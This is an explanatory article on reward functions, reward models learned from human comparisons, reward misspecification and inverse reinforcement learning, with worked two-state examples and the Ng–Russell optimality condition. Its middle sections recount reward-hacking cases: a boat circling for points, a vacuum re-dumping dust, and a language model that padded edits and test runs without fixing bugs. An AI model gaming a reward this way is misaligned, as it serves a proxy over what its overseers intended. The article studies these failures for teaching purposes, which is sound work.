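# Reward models as substitutes for environment rewards, and their link to inverse reinforcement learning

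## What is a reward function, and what does a reward model stand in for?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step. It comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or to each action in each situation. For a chess program, the rule can be as short as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. For many other tasks, such as writing a helpful answer to a question, nobody has a rule that is both short and reliable. Engineers instead fit a function, called a reward model, to human data, usually judgements about which of two attempts is better, and train the agent on the model's output.

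Reward models are now a standard part of training chatbots, but the idea of inferring a reward function from human data is older. Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from around 2000, takes behaviour, such as a skilled person's driving, and infers a reward function that would explain it. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the two practices as sharing a high-level problem statement but differing so much in implementation and focus that people often treat them as separate fields. Whether they make the same inference depends on what each assumes about the people who supplied the data.

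### The Markov decision process

Most of the theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each discrete time step, the agent is in a state $s$, chooses an action $a$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. Lambert begins with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the transitions are how the temperature changes after each action. A reward function $R(s)$ for this task could give 1 when the room is within a degree of the target and 0 otherwise.

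"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. This is mainly a requirement on how the state is chosen. If it matters whether the room is already warming or cooling, the state has to include the rate of change as well as the temperature.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A sensible thermostat policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

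$$G = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \cdots$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, and the sum stays finite even if the trajectory never ends. The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average return the policy earns from that state onwards. We take an average because both the policy and the transitions may be random.

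An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) points out that a reward function and the transition probabilities together determine the value function and the optimal policy, up to ties between equally good actions. Since the states, actions and transitions only describe what is possible, $R$ specifies everything about what the agent *should* do apart from the discount factor.

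### A world with two states

A toy world with two states, A and B, can illustrate these quantities. The action "stay" always keeps the agent in its current state, and "switch" always moves it to the other. The reward depends only on the agent's current state, with $R(A) = 0$ and $R(B) = 1$. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that sits in B forever collects 1 at every step, so its return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. An agent that starts in A and switches gets 0 for its step in A. From the next step on it is in B, with a return of 10 ahead of it, discounted once: $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The same reasoning works for any policy in this world, because the value of a state is always its own reward plus the discounted value of the state that comes next:

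$$V^\pi(s) = R(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')$$

This is the Bellman equation in the simple form it takes when nothing is random. Only four policies always choose the same action in a given state, so we can compare them all in a small table.

| Action in A | Action in B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 0 | 10 |
| switch | stay | 9 | 10 |
| stay | switch | 0 | 1 |
| switch | switch | 4.74 | 5.26 |

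Going to B and staying there is best from either starting point. Under that policy, the value of B is 10 and the value of A is 9.

A single wrong move lowers the return only a little. An agent in A that waits one step and then goes to B earns $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ instead of 9. An agent in B that leaves once and comes straight back earns $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$ instead of 10. Each of these returns is an action value, written $Q(s, a)$, which is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the best policy.

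State A's value of 9 depends on when the reward is counted. Abbeel and Ng count the reward of the agent's current state. The other common convention counts the reward when the agent arrives in the next state, which would give both A and B a value of 10. The best policy is the same under both conventions.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that Markov reward functions can express many tasks, but not all of them. The two-state world provides an example. Suppose the only goal is for the agent to use the same action in both states, whichever action it is. If "always stay" and "always switch" were both optimal, then both actions would be optimal in each state, so a policy that stayed in one state and switched in the other would be optimal too. No assignment of rewards to states and actions can therefore make both of the desired policies optimal while ruling out the mixed ones.

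### Reward, value and policy are different things

These three are different, though people easily confuse them because each in some sense describes good behaviour. In state A, the reward is 0 but the value is 9, because A is one step from a state that gives reward forever. Value also depends on the transitions. If the switch in A jams so that the agent can never leave, the value of A drops from 9 to 0, although the reward function is unchanged.

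Swapping the controls shows how a reward function differs from a policy. "Switch" now keeps the agent where it is and "stay" moves it, but the reward is still 1 in B and 0 in A. An agent that plans again from the reward function uses "stay" in A and "switch" in B, and gets the same returns as before, 9 starting from A and 10 starting from B. An agent that keeps the old policy uses "switch" in A and remains there forever, with a return of 0. If it starts in B, it moves to A after one step and remains there.

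Abbeel and Ng say the entire field presupposes that, of the three, the reward function is the briefest, most robust and most transferable definition of a task. The example of the rewired controls illustrates this presupposition but doesn't prove it. The reward function carried over because only the transitions had changed. If someone had moved the payoff from B to A instead, the old reward function would have been wrong, and so would every plan built on it.

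Reward models and value functions are easy to confuse in software for language models, because they can both be a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number. Lambert distinguishes them by what the number means and how engineers train the model. The usual reward model gives one score to a finished response and learns from comparisons between responses. The value function estimates the return still to come at every token, and learns by regression on the current policy's own output during reinforcement learning. It helps the learning algorithm pursue the objective that the reward model defines.

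### The slot that a reward model fills

In the textbook description of reinforcement learning, the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The reward counts as part of the environment, even when the machine running the agent also computes it, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to set it at will.

The label "environment reward" is a little misleading, because physical surroundings do not produce numerical rewards. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) observes that the reward usually comes from a person who has explicitly programmed a function from the agent's observations and actions to rewards. People then treat that function as a fixed feature of the world.

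A reward model replaces only the reward that the environment would otherwise supply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested this in Atari video games and simulated robots. They withheld the reward that the game or simulator would normally give the agent at each step. Instead, a neural network trained on human judgements computed a reward from the agent's observations and actions. The simulator still supplied everything else. This left what they called "a traditional reinforcement learning problem", which they solved with existing algorithms, using settings that had already worked for ordinary rewards.

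Their reward model kept changing during training as new judgements came in, unlike an ordinary environment reward, which stays fixed. They therefore favoured algorithms that tolerate a changing reward, and on the robot tasks they adjusted the setting that keeps the agent exploring. They also rescaled the model's output to an average of zero and a constant spread, because their data left the zero point of the reward undetermined. The agent still took actions and received a new state and a reward after each one.

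A reward model can approximate a known reward function or take the place of one that nobody has written. In the benchmark tasks of Christiano and colleagues, it approximated a programmed reward that they had hidden, so they could score the finished agent against that reward. They also describe where the method would be useful in practice, which is when no such function is available and one can only watch the agent and judge how well it satisfies a person's preferences. That a "true" reward function lies behind those judgements is a further assumption.

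### Text generation as a decision process with no reward

Language models belong to the second case. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation as an MDP in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. The starting state is a prompt. The language model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In their example, the prompt is "The color of the sky", and the model picks "is" and then "blue", completing the trajectory in two actions. In general, a trajectory ends when the model produces an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit.

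The transitions in text generation are unusually simple, because appending a given token to a given text has only one possible result, which is known in advance. Sun and van der Schaar group text generation with board games, where the rules determine what each move does, and list Atari games and robot control among the tasks with unknown transitions. Anyone who has the language model can therefore generate as many trajectories as their computing resources allow, without wearing out a robot or building a simulator.

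The reward is the one component with no counterpart in text generation, because appending words doesn't produce a number for how good the text is. Sun and van der Schaar therefore call text generation an MDP without a reward function, written MDP\R, a notation that Abbeel and Ng had used for learning from an expert's behaviour. Sun and van der Schaar include mathematics, even though a program can check a final answer by rule, because they argue that no oracle for correctness exists and the reward still has to come from data. The discount factor does have a clear meaning. At $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as a correct answer of 300, and below 1 the shorter one is better.

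Lambert describes the same kind of training as a single step, in which the prompt $x$ is the state, the entire response $y$ is one action, and the episode then ends, with no transitions or discounting. The reward model gives the whole response one score, $r(x, y)$. The token-by-token version has the same return if every token except the last earns 0, the last earns the score of the finished response, and $\gamma$ is 1. The single-action version is usually more convenient for thinking about human judgements, because people judge whole responses. It fits less well when a model holds a conversation or operates other software, since each response then affects what comes next. The token-by-token version also needs amending in these cases, because nobody knows in advance what the other party will reply.

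Lambert concludes that training language models on human feedback is in practice very different from traditional reinforcement learning. Much of the difference is that the policy starts as a capable language model instead of a random one, and that the task has a single step. Using a reward model is by itself a smaller change, as the earlier Atari and robot experiments showed.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and cloning

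A demonstration is a trajectory that a person or expert produces by doing the task, and a comparison is a judgement that one trajectory or response is better than another. Behavioural cloning copies demonstrations by supervised learning, with no reward anywhere: it looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as probable as possible,

$$\pi_{\text{BC}} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}} \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

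In the two-state world, a demonstration might start in A, switch to B and stay there. Cloning it gives the right policy, "switch in A, stay in B", but doesn't assign a reward to either state. In a comparison, a person might choose between the sequences A, B, B and A, A, A. Christiano and colleagues call a person's preferences "generated by" a reward function if the person prefers whichever segment has the larger undiscounted sum of rewards. The sums here are 2 and 0, so a person whose preferences were generated by $R$ would choose the first sequence, and that choice is evidence that B has a higher reward than A.

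A language model is first trained on a large body of text, then given supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Sun and van der Schaar class both stages as behavioural cloning, because in both the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The model therefore has a policy, often a capable one, before anyone has defined a reward for it.

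## Why learn a reward function instead of writing one?

Text generation has no built-in reward, so someone has to supply one. The simplest way is to write it as a rule, and engineers do this where they can. They have reason to learn a reward from human data instead when people can recognise the goal but not state it, when several goals conflict, when the rule they can write has a loophole, or when the outcome they care about is too rare, slow or expensive to measure. Many tasks have more than one of these problems.

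### Goals that people can recognise but not write down

Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. A written reward would have to define a backflip in terms of the robot's positions and speeds, and it isn't clear how to do that. But a person can easily recognize a backflip in a video. The researchers compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of their time, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. Demonstrating the movement would have been difficult because no human has a body like Hopper's.

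The researchers also used 800 comparisons to teach a simulated running robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in the game Enduro to keep level with the traffic. They gave all of this feedback themselves and could judge the results only by watching, so these cases show that the method can work, but not how reliably.

Like the backflip, many everyday tasks are hard to write a reward for. Christiano and colleagues mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings. Similarly, a reader can often say which of two summaries of an article is better without having a formula for a good one. An obvious rule, such as counting the words a summary shares with the article, would give the highest score to a copy of the article.

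### Goals that have to be traded off

People can easily list what they want from a self-driving car: it should arrive soon, avoid collisions and obey the law. But a reward is a single number, so the designer has to decide how much each goal counts relative to the others. Suppose a car earns 1 for every kilometre and loses $C$ for every collision. If it crashes once every $d$ kilometres, it earns $d - C$ over each $d$ kilometres, while a parked car earns 0. Driving therefore earns more than parking whenever $d$ is greater than $C$, so by choosing $C$ the designer chooses how often a car may crash before it would do better to stay parked.

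*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated break-even points of this kind for published reward functions. One function, designed for turning at intersections where the view is blocked, broke even at 0.11 km per collision. The calculation assumed a path six lane widths long, or about 20 metres, so this is one crash in every five or six turns. It is hard to believe that anyone would have chosen that rate directly. Raising the collision penalty can also go wrong, because a learner that still crashes often may then learn not to drive.

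*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that none of the existing safety standards defines safety in a form that a reward function for driving could use. The simplest rewards it describes are negative for a collision and 0 otherwise, so a near miss scores the same as a careful drive. If the reward is instead learned from people's comparisons of whole drives, they still have to weigh safety against other goals, but they do so case by case, and nobody has to set the weights in advance.

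### Written rewards with a loophole

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for each gram of dust it collects, and so ejects its dust to collect it again. In a room with 100 grams of dust, the robot can earn at most 100 by simply cleaning, but it can earn unlimited reward by repeatedly dumping and collecting the dust. The rule looks well specified because collecting dust usually goes along with a clean floor, but it doesn't measure whether the floor is clean, which is what the owner wanted.

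OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players earn points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but its average score was still 20 percent higher than that of human players.

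The learning algorithm worked correctly here, since circling the lagoon scores more than finishing the race. A designer can close this loophole, for example by rewarding the agent for finishing, but only after noticing it. OpenAI suggested that human demonstrations would have helped, because nearly everyone tries to complete the course, and that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough. The post reports no test of either suggestion.

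### Outcomes that are too rare, slow or costly to measure

Sometimes a good measure exists but can't be applied often enough to train an agent. For many tasks, a person's verdict on every attempt would be a reasonable reward. But reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues call direct human feedback on that scale prohibitively expensive. With a reward model, they needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions in their experiments. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for the same run cost about $25.

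Other outcomes arrive late. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The goal is the patient's recovery, which comes only at the end of treatment, so a developer might instead learn a reward from choices between transcripts of professional therapy sessions.

Success can also be so rare that the agent never achieves it during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes efforts to train a language model to repair software, with a reward only for a working repair. The learning algorithm needed some of the model's attempts at a problem to score higher than others, so it could learn nothing from a problem when every attempt scored 0.

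### Partial credit and how it misfires

The traditional remedy for rare success is to write shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for steps along the way. In the software case, the model earned points for actions such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a list of changes. Its attempts then received different scores, which allowed training to continue. But the model learned to make more edits and run more tests without fixing the bugs. *What Broke & Why* attributes this to the choice of what to reward, not to shaping itself.

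Two older cases appear in a 1999 paper on shaping by Ng, Harada and Russell, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells both. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. An agent on a simulated bicycle, from work by Randløv and Alstrøm, earned reward for moving towards a goal but lost none for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on part of each one. *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) reported a similar failure in another soccer simulation, where a striker given small rewards for dribbling and for moving to the ball ended up standing on it. That striker scored 1.7 goals on average, while an agent that had to reach a minimum total reward, which the small rewards alone couldn't provide, scored 74.

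We can reproduce the mistake from the bicycle example in the two-state world, where the best policy is to go to B and stay there. Suppose we add a bonus of 2 for every move from A to B. Staying in B still has a return of 10, but switching back and forth forever, starting from B, now has a return of 14.74 and becomes the best policy. Under the original reward, its return is only 5.26. Any bonus above 1 has this effect. The agent has no reason to circle if leaving B subtracts the same bonus, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a family of shaping rewards along these lines leaves the best policy unchanged. DeepMind (2020) also counts CoastRunners as a shaping failure, with the targets serving as partial credit for getting around the course.

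Marklund and colleagues show that a small misplaced reward can produce the worst possible behaviour. Their agent spends most of its time in a waiting state with reward 0. It can reach a goal with a large reward only through an intermediate state with reward −1, and after the goal it returns to the waiting state. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and the agent has a 1 in 50 chance of leaving the waiting state at each step. A full round then takes 52 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.37 per step.

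A designer might now reward the intermediate state with 1, a twentieth of the goal's reward, because it lies on the way to the goal. A full round then earns 21, or about 0.40 per step, but an agent that stops in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. Stopping there is now the best policy, even though under the original reward it earns −1 per step, the lowest rate possible in this world. This happens because the agent can't reach the goal often but can stay in the intermediate state for as long as it likes. Similarly, a cured patient leaves and earns the imaginary therapist nothing more, so the therapist may do best by having patients resist a compulsion for one minute, over and over, without ever building up to longer periods.

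Designers often discover such problems by watching the agent, then patch the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions to a challenge to make a simulated skeleton walk. One team found that the original reward penalized not moving so lightly that agents stood still. They multiplied the penalty by 8, with a cap, and then added penalties for straight knees, legs pointing sideways, a pelvis or feet facing the wrong way, and crossed legs. They used only penalties because agents in their trials had exploited positive rewards. The patches helped the skeleton walk and turn, but this method requires someone to notice each failure and find a formula for it.

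### Inverse reward design

A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind, and checks that it produces the right behaviour in those. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer intended, and interpret it in light of the environments the designer wrote it for. They call this inference problem inverse reward design.

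"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer named Alice who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function only on dirt and grass, and never thinks about lava. When the robot later encounters lava, her reward function, taken literally, gives it no reason to avoid the lava.

The method describes each trajectory $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. Alice's intended weights are $w^*$, the weights she wrote are $\tilde{w}$, and her training environment is $\tilde{M}$.

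The first step is a choice model for Alice, a rule for which weights she is likely to write given what she wants:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde{\phi}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average feature list of the trajectories the robot produces when it follows $\tilde{w}$ in the training environment. Under this model, Alice is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, judged by her true intentions. $\beta$ sets how good we assume she is at this.

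The second step reverses the model with Bayes' rule. For any candidate $w$, the probability that it is what Alice intended is

$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w),$$

where $P(w)$ is its probability before anyone has seen Alice's reward. The numerator is large if $w$ gives a high score to the behaviour that Alice's reward produced. The denominator $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards that Alice could have written instead, so a candidate gains nothing by giving every behaviour a high score.

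The training environment has no lava, so the lava feature is 0 in every trajectory there, whatever reward Alice writes. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by 0 in both the numerator and the denominator. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot stays exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, even though Alice's reward gives lava a definite weight. The robot does learn about grass, because a different grass weight could have changed its path.

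In the third step, the robot plans with this uncertainty by sampling a set of reward functions from the posterior and looking for the trajectory whose lowest score across the set is highest. Some of the sampled functions penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. Maximising the average score wouldn't account for the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with a single reward function, the mean of the posterior.

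The same reasoning applies to loopholes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot two terrain sensors that always agreed in training, so the training behaviour couldn't reveal which one Alice cared about. In the test environment, one sensor read some cells as the target while the other read them as grass. A robot that took the reward literally could mistake these cells for the target, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

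The denominator is hard to compute, because each alternative reward requires solving a new planning problem. One approximation uses a sample of alternatives. Another treats Alice's written reward as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, and applies the formulas of inverse reinforcement learning to them.

The inverse reward design experiments used small grid maps and measured how many runs touched lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. Inverse reward design with worst-case planning touched lava in fewer runs than planning that took the reward literally. It still avoided lava when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 noisy numbers for each cell. Every method did much worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had only the classes dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could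 label lava as a target before any planning began.

These results are encouraging, but the designer was simulated and the reward functions were linear. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

### What a written reward still does better

A written reward stays fixed, and people can inspect it. Anyone who reads the scoring rule of CoastRunners can work out why the boat circles. A learned reward is usually a large neural network with no such rule to read, and it has errors of its own. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for Pong only on comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. OpenAI warned in its post on CoastRunners that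 a neural network could assign high reward to situations that match no reasonable goal. This problem grows when a policy trains hard against the model.

Learning a reward doesn't necessarily avoid the problems of partial credit either. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent trained with a learned reward to play the game Montezuma's Revenge. It climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there indefinitely, evidently because people had given credit for getting close. Credit for partial progress can also help. In Enduro, human judges rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's real score.

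A written rule can also include things that judges don't see. The standard rewards for the simulated robots penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from their comparison because a person watching can't see torques directly.

Board games such as chess and Go are the clearest case for writing the reward function by hand. The rules define winning, and winning is the whole goal, so the designer has nothing to trade off and the score matches what the designer wants. A computer can also play both sides and get the result of each game with little time or computation. Christiano and colleagues note that the recent successes of large-scale reinforcement learning, including a program that mastered Go, had come in domains with a well-specified reward. A model of human opinions about who was playing well would only add errors to a result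 that the rules already give exactly.

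## How can a reward function be inferred from optimal behaviour?

When nobody can write a good reward function for a task but an expert can do it well, the expert's behaviour is evidence about the reward. A driver who slows down outside a school, for example, presumably gives some weight to children's safety. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms infer a reward function from such behaviour. The first ones assumed that the expert behaves optimally.

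### Inverse optimal control

Control engineers asked this question first. They often design a controller by choosing a cost, such as fuel burned plus distance off course, and then computing the control law (the rule that sets the controls) that minimises the total cost. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) stated the reverse problem of finding every cost for which a given control law is optimal. He fully analysed this problem for linear systems with one control variable and a quadratic cost.

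Suppose a controller sets the rate $u$ at which an error $x$ changes, and minimises the total over time of the penalty $qx^2 + ru^2$, where $q$ and $r$ are positive weights on error and effort. The optimal control law is $u = -\sqrt{q/r}\,x$. Anyone who observes the law $u = -2x$ can therefore infer that $q$ is four times $r$, but not whether the weights are 4 and 1 or 400 and 100. The law $u = 2x$ makes the error grow and isn't optimal for any positive weights, so an observer who saw it would learn that the controller isn't minimising a penalty of this form.

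Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the cost may also contain the product of $x$ and $u$, every linear law of this sort is optimal for some cost. For example, the cost $(u - 2x)^2$ contains this product and is never negative, and the law $u = 2x$ keeps it at zero. But this cost only penalises departures from the law already observed. Assuming that behaviour is optimal therefore does very little to identify the objective unless the candidate objectives are restricted.

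### Russell's statement of the problem

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning. In his version, an observer has to find the reward function that an agent is optimising. The observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body.

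An observer who lacks any of these inputs can misread the behaviour. A driver who runs a stop sign hidden behind a tree looks indifferent to stop signs, unless the observer knows what the driver could see. A horse that never climbs ladders seems to dislike them, unless the observer knows what a horse's body can do. Watching a driver only on empty roads doesn't show how the driver weighs speed against the risk of hitting another car.

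An article on the discussion site LessWrong describes Russell's motivations for IRL. The reward functions of people and animals can't be observed directly, but IRL might reconstruct them. Russell cites studies of foraging bees and of when horses change from a trot to a gallop. IRL might also help a machine learn a task from a demonstrator by first inferring the demonstrator's reward function.

Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Lecture notes from McGill University (2024) list theirs as the first such formulation.

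### When does a reward carry over to a new situation?

Behavioural cloning is simpler than inferring a reward function. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), Ng and Russell justified inferring one by arguing that a reward function defines a task more concisely and transferably than a policy does. Abbeel and Ng later repeated this argument.

The claim about length can be checked on the grid maps from Abbeel and Ng's experiments. Each map has 128 by 128 cells, so a policy must specify 16,384 actions. The reward is constant within each 16-by-16 block, so 64 numbers describe it completely, and only about six of them are nonzero. But the reward is short partly because it leaves out how the environment behaves. To work out the 16,384 actions from it, the agent also needs the transition probabilities and enough computing power to plan with them.

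Whether a reward transfers better than a policy is harder to settle. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward function still applies. For example, a hiker on dry ground might walk 10 steps along a ledge instead of taking a 14-step detour. If ice then creates a 1 in 10 chance of falling on each crossing, a policy copied from the hiker still takes the ledge. A planner that has the hiker's reward function takes the detour if a fall is worse than 40 extra steps, because a tenth of that penalty then outweighs the four steps the detour adds.

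But the hiker's behaviour on dry ground shows only that she prefers not to step off the ledge. It is consistent with a penalty for falling equal to 20 steps or 20,000. The inferred reward leads to the right choice on ice only if the inferred penalty happens to be on the correct side of 40.

A reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly can also lead to the wrong behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose an observer of the two-state world sees the agent go to B and stay there, and infers a reward of 9 for pressing "switch" in A, −9 for pressing it in B, and 0 for pressing "stay". The observed behaviour is optimal under this reward. Then someone swaps the controls, so that "switch" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" moves it. An agent that plans with the inferred reward now presses "switch" in A forever and collects 9 each time, although the real reward there is 0. If it starts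 in B, it first moves to A. An inferred reward that gave more to state B than to state A would still have led the agent to go to B and remain there.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares IRL with its counterpart in economics, state the general result that rewards implying identical behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can imply different behaviour under another. They still think the main reason for economists to infer preferences is to predict behaviour in new circumstances. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour can't show directly what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences, then simulated how they would trade cars under other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower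 tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. These results depend on the model having found the right preferences. If Danish car taxes had varied more, a model that only summarised behaviour could have made some of these predictions too.

Even when only the transitions change, an inferred reward transfers only if it is right about the distinctions that matter under the new ones, and the observed behaviour can't guarantee that.

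### The condition for a policy to be optimal

Ng and Russell's first result describes every reward function that fits a given policy. They start with a finite number of states, known transition probabilities, a known policy and a reward that depends only on the state. To keep the notation short, we can relabel the actions in each state so that the policy always chooses the action called $a_1$. The policy is then optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

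$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0.$$

Here $R$ is the list of rewards, one for each state. $P_a$ is a table with one row per state, and each row gives the probabilities of the next state after action $a$. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the inequality must hold in every row.

The middle term equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \cdots$, which counts how often the policy will visit each state from each starting point, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these counts by the rewards gives $V$, the value of each state under the policy, which is also the solution to the Bellman equation $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. The first term compares where $a_1$ leads with where $a$ leads, so each row of the condition requires the policy's action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those the alternative leads to.

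Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition in a few lines. A policy is optimal if no single change of action, followed by a return to the policy, raises the return:

$$R + \gamma P_{a_1} V \;\ge\; R + \gamma P_a V.$$

The current state's reward and the factor $\gamma$ appear on both sides, so they cancel. Replacing $V$ with $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the result.

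IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes the optimality requirement as a comparison between the observed policy and every other policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are over a million policies that choose one fixed action in each state. Ng and Russell's version needs only 30 inequalities, three for each state. These are enough because a policy that no single change of action can improve is already optimal. Policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm, uses the same condition to decide when to stop.

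### What the two-state world reveals

Suppose we watch an agent that switches in A and stays in B. Its own action $a_1$ leads to B from either state, and the alternative $a$ leads to A from either state. With the states in the order A, B and $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$P_{a_1} - P_a = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.9\,P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

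The second matrix contains the discounted visits. From A, the agent spends one step in A and then a discounted total of 9 in B. From B, it spends 10 in B and none in A. The values are therefore $V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B)$ and $V(B) = 10R(B)$, and both rows of the condition reduce to

$$V(B) - V(A) = R(B) - R(A) \ge 0.$$

The agent's behaviour shows only that B's reward is at least as high as A's. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B fit, but so do 0 and 1,000, or −5 and −4. Rewards of 0 for both also fit, because any behaviour would then be optimal.

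*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons for this kind of ambiguity. A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward does not change which behaviour is optimal, and two quite different rewards may both make the observed behaviour optimal. The third reason causes little trouble in the two-state world because it has so few states. If we add a third state, C, and the agent still always heads straight for B, we learn that B is at least as good as A and C, but not whether A is better than C, which we would need to know if B became unreachable.

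### Choosing one reward from many

Ng and Russell deal with the ambiguity by preferring, among all the rewards that satisfy the condition, one that is small and clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. As The Gradient describes it, their method adds up, over all states, the gap in value between the policy's action and the next-best action, then subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total absolute size of the rewards. It chooses the rewards that maximise the result, keeping each within a fixed bound in either direction because the gaps could otherwise grow forever. This is a linear programme, the maximisation of a linear expression under linear constraints, and ordinary software solves large ones quickly.

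In the two-state world with a bound of 1, and with a common factor of $\gamma$ left out of the gaps, the task is to maximise

$$2\,\bigl(R(B) - R(A)\bigr) - \lambda\,\bigl(|R(A)| + |R(B)|\bigr), \qquad -1 \le R(A), R(B) \le 1.$$

For any $\lambda$ below 2, the answer is $R(A) = -1$ and $R(B) = 1$. These values are at the bounds, so a bound of 10 would give −10 and 10. For any $\lambda$ above 2, the penalty outweighs the gaps and both rewards are 0, which is the useless answer that the method was supposed to exclude. The original rewards of 0 and 1 are not the single best answer for any $\lambda$. The data show only that B is better than A, and the bounds and the penalty determine the actual values.

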